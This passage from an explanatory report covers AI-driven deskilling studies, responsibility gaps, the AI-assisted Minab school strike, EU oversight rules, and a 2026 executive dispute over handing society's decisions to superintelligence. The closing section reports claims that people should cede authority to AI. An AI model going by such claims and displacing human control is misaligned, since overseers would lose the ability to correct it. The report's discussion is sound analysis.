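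Much of the drop came from a few people. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 6 per 100 colonoscopies.

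#### A Norwegian trial found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
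|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the inexperienced doctors. Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The inexperienced doctors seemed to have improved, but the gain almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctors did the colonoscopies, because those with lower detection rates did few in the last period.

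This trial does not contradict the Polish study, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive without losing the ability to spot an adenoma. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

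The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice between the first and last periods, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, but practice over time could have hidden a loss there too.

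Budzyń and colleagues have since called their study "hypothesis-generating". In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) also treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs better studies. The evidence makes a short-term drop plausible when doctors switch between working with and without AI, but it does not establish a lasting loss of skill.

### Programmers who learn with AI

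The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because researchers have tested it in randomised experiments. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes one run through an Anthropic research programme. In it, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o for help, including complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

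The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. They were not significantly faster on average. All of them finished both tasks, while four people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging. People without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI, and they probably learned how the library worked by fixing them. Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did.

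| Use of AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
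| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Those who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well as people without AI. This suggests that using AI doesn't have to prevent learning, but the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so more curious or more able programmers may have been more likely to ask about concepts.

The experiment also lasted only about an hour. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people had picked up while doing them. The programmers might have caught up after a month of using Trio. They received a flat fee, were told to work fast, and did not need Trio for their jobs. Someone who expects to maintain the code for years has more reason to learn how it works.

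*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with a coding agent. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web game based on noughts and crosses. One randomly chosen group used an agent that edited their code. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The group with the agent built better games in less time, but understood their own code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

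All the students then had to extend their games without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, because they started with code that worked better. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, students who had used the agent did worse. The study measured whether students understood one program, not whether they became better programmers.

Evidence from longer courses is less worrying. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of 1,069 students learning to program. On average, students who had learned with AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher in exams than students who had not (interval −0.18 to +0.47). The gains came from studies that let students use AI in the exam. So there is no clear evidence that the average student learned either less or more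 with AI.

### When a profession stops producing skilled people

A shortage of skilled people would develop slowly. In a profession of 1,000 people with 30-year careers, about 33 retire each year and 33 beginners replace them. If employers halved their hiring, the profession would still have more than 830 people after ten years. AI could easily do the missing work, so people might not notice a problem. But the profession would have about 170 fewer people with up to ten years' experience, and it could not replace them quickly.

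Companies' usual data would not show this either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that records of AI use at work show how people apply skills they already have, but provide much less evidence about whether newcomers are gaining any. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper does not claim that AI is already reducing learning across the workforce.

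*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. It looked for a style of practice that resembles AI use. Users who showed more of this style tended to improve more slowly, except among those linked to the teams of two elite contests. The researchers suggest that contests that ban AI select people who use it to support their practice and exclude people who use it to avoid practising. The study inferred AI use from behaviour and can't show that AI caused the difference.

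If this explanation is right, professions could keep finding skilled people by testing them without AI. But a test can only select people who have already learned the skills, so it doesn't help an employer whose beginners never got the practice.

### What people lose in each arrangement

Morris and colleagues placed loss of skill at the lowest level of AI use, where the AI is only a tool. La Malfa and colleagues also associated it more with AI that helps people than with AI that replaces them. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong if AI agents took on 2,078 tasks from a US government database of jobs. The model also labelled each scenario by whether the AI assisted a worker or replaced one.

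| Risk | Share of all scenarios | AI assists | AI replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability erosion | 21.3% | 97% | 3% |
| Psychological and social harm | 4.1% | 88% | 12% |
| Operational failures | 8.9% | 17% | 83% |
| Damage to reputation | 6.2% | 28% | 72% |
| Financial losses | 5.8% | 9% | 91% |
| Physical harm | 5.6% | 32% | 68% |
| Job displacement | 1.0% | 1% | 99% |

Many risks to workers therefore arise mainly where AI assists them, while risks to organisations arise mainly where it replaces people. Physical harm and job displacement are exceptions because they hurt people but mostly arise where AI replaces them.

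The percentages count how often a language model predicted each risk. They don't measure observed harms or how often the risks will occur. The 45 workers who rated samples from their own occupations found them plausible, at 4.03 out of 5 on average, but plausible events can be rare. The definitions also produce part of the pattern. When AI replaces the worker in a scenario, nobody is left doing the task who could lose the skill, so the same loss may appear as job displacement.

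In human-led work, people risk losing the skills they leave to the AI, such as drafting or remembering the syntax of a programming language. This probably does little harm to an experienced architect. It is more likely to hurt a beginner, because many people learn by writing poor drafts and fixing them.

When people share work with an AI, they practise only the parts they keep. If the AI looks for polyps while the doctor steers the camera, the doctor gets less practice at finding polyps. Patients may then suffer when the AI is unavailable. The division of work may also become harder to reverse, because the AI's advantage at finding polyps grows as the doctor's skill declines.

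Supervisors risk losing their understanding of how the whole job fits together, which they need to handle exceptions. In about 80% of La Malfa and colleagues' capability-erosion scenarios, workers stop questioning or checking what an agent produces. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) links incomplete checking of AI-written code to weaker comprehension of it, so a developer who skips checks now may be less able to do them later. Knowing a team's shared conventions can help developers understand code written by someone else or by an agent. If the checks fail, the software's users are hurt. Beginners may also lose out, since the AI-designed civil service teams that Ledingham and colleagues studied had fewer junior posts.

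With a superhuman AI, getting worse at a task matters less as long as the AI is available. But people may also lose the ability to understand its results. Experts could explain the Aaronson-Ambainis proof partly because they had worked on the problem themselves. If students stop attempting such problems because an AI will solve them first, fewer people will be able to explain what the AI has found. This would also hurt people who have to act on results that nobody can explain to them.

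### Is it like losing long division?

People have lost many skills without much harm. Most adults are slow at long division, and calculators have made this unimportant. In a 2025 letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues compare medical AI to calculators and autopilots. They argue that doctors who put less effort into spotting polyps may put more into exposing hidden areas of the bowel and deciding how to handle what they find. They think this shift is dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong.

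People need the underlying skill less with a calculator than with an autopilot. A calculator is almost always right and available, and people can notice that a restaurant bill is ten times too high without doing long division. An autopilot can return control to the pilot, who then has to fly manually. In their published reply, Budzyń and colleagues cite evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying.

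How often the tool is available can decide whether patients gain or lose. Suppose the Polish drop was real and AI caused all of it. Let *a* be the percentage of colonoscopies in which doctors find an adenoma with AI on, and *p* the share of colonoscopies with AI on. Overall detection is better than it was before AI if

*pa* + (1 − *p*) × 22.4 > 28.4

The answer depends heavily on *a*. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points, but that gain could be over doctors' original rate or over a rate that deskilling had already reduced.

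| Assumption about AI's benefit | Detection with AI on | Share of colonoscopies that need AI |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1 points above the original rate | 36.5% | Over 43% |
| 8.1 points above the reduced rate | 30.5% | Over 74% |
| As in the Polish centres | 25.3% | Even 100% is not enough |

Under the first assumption, a hospital with a dependable system could accept the loss of skill, as people accepted getting worse at long division. Under the last, patients would have been better off if the hospital had never bought the system.

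#### Checking and setting goals

The argument that people can safely lose a skill once a tool has it, as with arithmetic and calculators, is weaker for checking, because people need that skill when the tool is wrong. Checking also draws on experience of doing the work. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI users fell furthest behind at debugging, the skill they would need to find faults in an AI's code.

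People can safely give up some checking if another reliable method replaces it. Lean can check the steps of a formal proof, so mathematicians may lose some of their skill at checking steps without making any proof less certain. Where an AI is right 99% of the time, most people's corrections would make its answers worse. But somebody has to establish that accuracy and notice if an update changes it. A small group of specialists with good test cases might be enough, so not everyone in a profession has to keep the skill.

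The comparison with calculators mostly fails for setting goals. A calculator is reliable because people agree on the right answer. There is no agreed right answer for a client choosing between more storage and a bigger lobby, so no record of accuracy can justify leaving the choice to an AI. Clients may still want an AI's help working out what each option would cost.

People may also learn what to want by doing the work. An architect who has designed many lobbies knows which problems to raise with the client before anybody draws a plan. None of these experiments measured whether people who delegate become worse at setting goals. The closest evidence comes from Candelon and colleagues, whose self-automators left both decisions to GPT-4 and seemed to learn little about the business problem.

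### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. The records would show whether doctors' unaided performance is declining. But the practice is untested, and the Polish study gives reason to doubt that it would work. Doctors there did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, and their unaided detection still fell. If AI caused the decline, doing some of the work without AI did not prevent it.

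Practice without AI is also hard to enforce. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Students in Balepur and colleagues' study preferred the agent even though they said they understood their code less well with it. If AI helps doctors find more adenomas, patients seen on days when doctors practise without it lose that benefit, which is a reason to practise on simulators or recorded cases instead.

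Another option is for people to judge every case themselves before they see the AI's answer. This ought to preserve skill, but the evidence so far is about accuracy. The doctors in Campagner and colleagues' case studies all answered first, but the analysis did not cover whether they kept their skills. Sánchez's review suggests, as an untested idea, forming a hypothesis before consulting the AI. Judging first also gives up much of the time that AI could save, and it doesn't suit a tool that marks polyps on live video.

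Training with feedback has the best evidence behind it. *Tool and Trainer?* found that AI help during training can make people more accurate later, when they work without it. *AI Cosmos* (2026) found that people learned about 0.56 standard deviations more with an AI system designed for teaching than with an ordinary assistant. However, the study measured learning immediately afterwards, and the teaching system's advantage over a language model instructed to act as a teacher could be due to chance.

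*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better results in later colonoscopies by doctors who had trained with AI, but it covered only six endoscopists. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while the AI was on but showed no clear gain afterwards. Pointing out polyps to doctors may not teach them to find polyps themselves. Trainees might learn more if they searched first and the AI then showed them what they had missed.

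All these remedies depend on somebody giving beginners a chance to learn. A firm that will need skilled reviewers in ten years has to hire juniors now and let them do work that an agent could do more cheaply. The firm also risks losing them to a competitor that spent nothing on their training.

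## Who answers for the outcome

A reviewer who never learned to debug may approve an agent's faulty code and then have to answer for the damage. Most people would hesitate to put all the blame on the reviewer, because blame normally requires that a person knew what they were doing, or could have found out, and had enough control to act differently. Aristotle similarly excused people for what they did through ignorance or force.

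Ignorance isn't always an excuse. If a driver skips every brake check and the brakes fail, we blame them for skipping the checks, even though they didn't know the brakes were worn. Similarly, someone who understands little of what an AI did on a particular day may still be to blame for putting it to work untested.

### Knowledge and control in each arrangement

| Arrangement | What the person usually knows | What the person controls |
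|---|---|---|
| Human-led work | The reasons for nearly every part of the work | Nearly every decision |
| Shared work | Their own part well, the AI's part less well | Their own part, and whether to accept the AI's |
| Supervised AI work | The brief, the test results and whatever they have read | The brief, approval at key steps, and stopping |
| Human authority over superhuman AI | The AI's record, but often not why it gave this answer | The AI's purpose, and whether to use its answer |

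If an architect leads a design and a wall blocks the fire exit, the architect knew or should have known. If an AI places the storage rooms while the architect plans the lobby, the exit may end up blocked where the two parts meet, and the architect had less reason to check there. A supervisor who approves an agent's design could have rejected it, but may have read only a fraction of the plans. If the agent is superhuman, even a supervisor who studies the plans carefully may not find the mistake.

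The decline is not always steady. A mathematician who can't follow an AI's proof but knows that Lean accepted it has a better reason to rely on it than a developer has for approving unread code.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold operators responsible for a machine because they can predict and steer it, and we hold the manufacturer responsible if it doesn't behave as the manual describes. Matthias argued that neither rule works for machines that learn. Their behaviour depends partly on what they learned after leaving the factory, and nobody can read what a neural network has learned the way an engineer reads the rules in an ordinary program. Some of these machines also learn by trial and error, so a mistake doesn't show that anybody built them badly. He concluded that nobody has enough control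 over some harms to be responsible for them, and that giving up such machines is unrealistic.

But people can often foresee a harm without predicting each instance of it. Suppose a company knows that its medical AI gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 cases, and hospitals will use it a million times a year. The company can expect about 100 dangerous answers a year, though nobody can tell which patients will receive them. It also controls whether the product is sold, so it meets both conditions for that decision. Selling the product may still be justified if doctors without the AI would make 300 such mistakes in the same cases.

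A real gap in responsibility arises only when nobody could have foreseen the harm, even in general terms, or when many people each contributed too little to it to deserve much blame. Philosophers call the second case the problem of many hands, and it is much older than AI.

### The moral crumple zone

People may assign blame even when nobody deserves much of it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who barely controlled the system takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator light led operators to think a valve had closed when it had stuck open.

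*A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams* (Parks, 2025) recounts a more recent case, in which a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software detected her six seconds before the impact but changed its classification of her several times. Uber had designed the car not to make an emergency stop by itself and relied on a safety driver, who was not paying enough attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

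The driver was at fault, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Nobody who designed the driver's job faced charges, although Bainbridge had explained decades earlier why people are bad at watching a machine that seldom requires intervention.

### How people divide the blame

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, April 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,801 participants, who tended to hold the human responsible, rather than the AI, when something went wrong.

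Participants read about a two-member team that approved bank loans. The team was randomly assigned to be either a person and an AI or two people. In the story, an audit found the team responsible for an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing indicated which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where 100 put all of it on the person being judged.

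| Study | Person being judged | Partner is a colleague | Partner is an AI | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | The participant | 40.8 | 47.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602 people), serious error | Another employee | 51.4 | 64.6 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor error | Another employee | 53.8 | 65.0 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296 people) | The participant | 48.5 | 58.9 | 0.52 |
| 4 (601 people) | Another employee | 55.1 | 64.1 | 0.40 |
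| 4 | The participant | 45.3 | 55.6 | 0.46 |

The effect size *d* is Hedges' *g* without the correction for small samples. (For the serious error in study 2, the paper prints both 64.6 and 65.6 as the average with an AI. The lower figure fits its other calculations.)

Participants assigned 7 to 13 points more responsibility to people paired with an AI than to people paired with a colleague, even when judging themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI as less free to choose. In the second study, differences in perceived autonomy accounted statistically for about 44% of the effect. But the researchers only measured these perceptions, so an experiment that varies them is needed to test whether they cause the effect. Participants also thought the AI had less of a mind, but this did not explain how they divided responsibility.

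In the first study, participants still gave the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility, though they blamed it less than they would have blamed a colleague. Opinions also varied more when the partner was an AI, which suggests that people have no settled rule for these cases.

The slider offered only two candidates for blame, so participants couldn't blame the bank's managers or the company that built the AI. The experiments therefore can't test Elish's main claim, that a worker takes blame that belongs to an organisation. They also used one kind of workplace and had no preregistered plan. Participants had nothing at stake, and an employee who might be dismissed could be much less willing to accept responsibility.

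### Meaningful human control

If people will blame a person anyway, that person needs enough control to make the blame fair. Campaigners and diplomats call this "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons, and the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They propose two conditions:

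- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An automatic brake that reliably stops for pedestrians could meet both if somebody at the manufacturer understands its limits and answers for it. Somebody could also approve a thousand actions a day without meeting either condition.

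The Uber car failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to a very strong reason to brake, a person in the road. It is also doubtful that the car met the tracing condition, which requires at least one person who both understands the software and knows that others would hold them responsible. The safety driver presumably knew the latter, but the engineers understood the software better.

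For superhuman AI, tracing is less demanding than it may sound. An official who uses a hurricane forecast has to know how often the model is wrong and in what kinds of storm, but doesn't have to follow the calculations behind the forecast.

Tracking is harder to apply, because people's reasons conflict. A passenger wants a smooth ride, and a pedestrian wants the car to brake at the slightest doubt. The definition doesn't determine whose reasons should take priority, or how reliably a system must respond to them.

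### Paying, volunteering and living with gaps

The law can make an organisation pay for harm without proof that anyone was careless. Under strict product liability, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If each dangerous answer from the medical AI led to €50,000 in compensation, 100 such answers a year would cost the company €5 million, so it would have a reason to spend up to that amount each year on preventing them.

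Compensation doesn't give a family an explanation of what happened. Parks treats accountability as answerability, meaning that someone can justify an action to the people it affected. He argues that nobody could do this after the Tempe crash, and that this was a second harm. Strict liability also does little for civilians in wartime. They generally can't claim compensation from the US military for combat deaths, although it sometimes makes voluntary payments.

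In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon before anyone uses it. They compare this to signing a blank cheque. A general who must answer for every mistake has a strong reason to demand good tests first. But signing doesn't give a person knowledge of the weapon or control over it. A junior officer who signs because a superior expects it becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures the officer couldn't prevent. The arrangement seems fair only if the person can refuse and can restrict how others use the weapon.

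John Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that people should sometimes welcome gaps in responsibility. When two patients need the last ventilator, either choice wrongs somebody, and the doctor who chooses may feel guilty for years. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare the doctor that guilt. The argument is most plausible when every option is bad and the public has agreed on how the machine should decide, but it is a weak defense of a mistake that somebody could have prevented.

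### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

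Evidence that the US was responsible comes from more than anonymous officials. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the agency's own investigation found that at least one US missile struck the school. The UN mission concluded that the building was the intended point of impact. If so, the missile hit where it was aimed, and the mistake was the choice of target. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Its report isn't legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected it.

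*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps people plan strikes. By 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry.

#### What officials have told reporters

Most details of how the school became a target come from people who spoke to reporters about an unpublished inquiry. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on such sources. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. Some analysts noticed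 the changes, but nobody entered them in the main database.

Bloomberg's sources said that Maven then included the site among its recommended targets, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts now took minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and changes in their role.

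CNN's sources described a more deliberate failure. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, they said officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence. The platform for developing targets contained alerts that it needed rechecking.

In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had cited sources who said people were at fault. This fits the later reports if the software passed on a false record and people failed to check it. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) similarly argues that AI may not have created the bad intelligence, but it helped turn it into a strike faster and left fewer chances to catch the error.

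#### What the companies say

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the strike (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

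Both companies have an interest in how the public sees the strike, and both statements could be true and still leave much of the question of responsibility open. Software can work as intended and still recommend a school as a target if the record it uses is wrong. If a person made the final decision, that would show who had the authority, but not what that person knew.

#### What the approver could have known

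The public doesn't know who approved the target, how long they had, or what was on their screen, but the press reports are enough for a conditional answer.

| Information | Where it reportedly was | Could the approver have had it? |
|---|---|---|
| The site was a military facility (false) | Main targeting database | Yes |
| The intelligence was old and needed checking | Alerts in the targeting platform | Probably, if the approver used the platform or somebody passed on the alerts |
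| The site had walls, separate entrances and a playground | Satellite images | Only if somebody compared old and new images |
| Analysts had noticed the changes | Outside the main database | Probably not |

Someone who saw only the database label could not have known that the building was a school. As Semafor points out, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. But someone who also saw an alert could have known that the label was unreliable. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* explains that intelligence officers are expected to check older records against newer images or data. The ignorance of an approver who saw the alert would be more like that of the driver who skipped the brake checks.

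The people approving targets may have had little time for each one. One person approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have under a minute and a half for each, but many people would have shared the work, and they may have prepared much of the list before the war.

If comparing old and new satellite images takes an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 125 people one eight-hour shift. The US military could have made time for this by starting earlier, assigning more analysts or striking fewer targets on the first day. So if the approver had only minutes, someone more senior had probably set that limit, and the approver may have had little power to change it. Woodcock and Dorsey report a Pentagon ambition of 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, the same check would need 1,000 people working at all times.

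Under the laws of war, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. Woodcock and Dorsey cite this duty from a treaty the US has never ratified, and point to the Pentagon's manual as well. They argue that whether the strike was legal depends partly on what commanders knew or should have known, and that the analysts' earlier concerns suggest they should have known of the risk. A former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency said in a Sky documentary that staff had warned for years about records overdue for review. The agency's rules required a review every three to five years.

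Woodcock and Dorsey also worry that, as fast targeting becomes normal, a very short check may come to count as all that is "feasible". But commanders help set the pace. If they choose one that leaves no time to check, the lack of time is a weak defence for them, though a better one for the person who had to work at that pace.

If the press reports are right, some people let the database go out of date, others bypassed warnings, and others cut the civilian-harm staff or set the pace. Each had part of the knowledge and control, so Minab looks like a problem of many hands rather than a clear responsibility gap. Blaming only the approver would make that person a moral crumple zone.

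So far, the larger failure has been that the US government has not answered to the families. An official told KEYT that the findings reached Central Command in April, and blamed the delay since then on failures that went back years and involved many layers. A complicated cause takes longer to investigate, but the government could have accepted responsibility for the strike before dividing the blame among its staff.

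Disasters of this kind also happen without AI. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards, whoever makes the decision. Without those checks, a military can't tell whether its AI has made such errors more or less common.

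### What the EU requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists, in unusually specific terms, what a person needs to oversee a "high-risk" AI system. This category includes many of the systems used for hiring, credit scoring, border control and medical devices. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not apply to a system like Maven in that role.

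Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
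- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police, border and asylum work.

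These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed amendments in 2026 that postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists directly, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

#### Could a weaker reviewer comply?

Article 14 does not require the overseer to be better at the task than the AI. Suppose a bank uses an AI that predicts defaults more accurately than any of its loan officers. An officer could still learn which applicants the AI was tested on, notice a sudden fall in approvals from one district, and switch the AI off. They could also disregard its prediction for an applicant whose file contains somebody else's debts. These tasks require information, time and authority more than the ability to judge better than the AI who will repay.

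Interpreting the output is harder. The officer may understand that a score of 8% means about 8 in 100 similar applicants default, but be unable to tell whether 8% is right for this applicant. The officer must also be able to override the score, but overriding it whenever they disagreed would probably make lending decisions worse, as happened in many experiments where people reviewed a stronger AI. If the overrides led to more wrongful refusals, they would work against the purpose of the article.

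A weaker reviewer could therefore probably comply by monitoring the system's overall behaviour and overriding it only for specific reasons, such as a mistake in the file. This is an interpretation, since the obligation does not yet apply and courts have not tested it. Whether such monitoring is enough also depends on the task. If an AI recommended how to reorganise a hospital and its overseer could not recognise a bad plan, a stop button alone would hardly make the oversight effective. The provider would also have to give the overseer some way to judge the plan, such as independent tests or results from similar hospitals.

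Article 14 gives workers some protection from becoming moral crumple zones, because the provider has to make oversight possible before anyone can expect a person to carry it out. An officer with ten seconds per application and no access to the file could reasonably say that the bank or the provider had failed first. An officer who had the file, the training and the time but still approved everything unread could not reasonably make that claim.

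## Whether people should keep the final say

A loan officer still has the final say on every loan even if they override a more accurate AI only when an applicant's file contains a mistake. The bank ends up with a worse decision each time the officer overturns a correct one. In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever give up the final say to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

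### The dispute of November 2026

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted a warning on X on 22 November, after an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that Wang found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", and wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

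Three days later, Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Mills cited people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, who said that some employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills doesn't say how many employees believe this.

Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said "we really want to turn it over" to AI, referring to life-critical decisions. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they made worse ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said earlier in November that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future".

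Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task from beginning to end. He opposes the first, and wrote that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination".

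Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes Anthropic's CEO as saying that more freedom for AI in driving, drug design or programming is "clearly desirable in many cases" and will save lives. He would still accept limits where automation destroys jobs too quickly, or where AI builds its own successors with too little supervision.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that other Anthropic leaders have supported a handover much more explicitly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees in *Being Against Handoverism*. He finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements and calls the Axios framing uncharitable,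 because anyone who runs a coding agent already lets AI make some decisions.

The executives' stated positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", and Altman used the same words about a gradual handover of society's future. Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with him. The executives' companies all sell AI that automates more and more work, so their products may be better evidence of their intentions than their statements.

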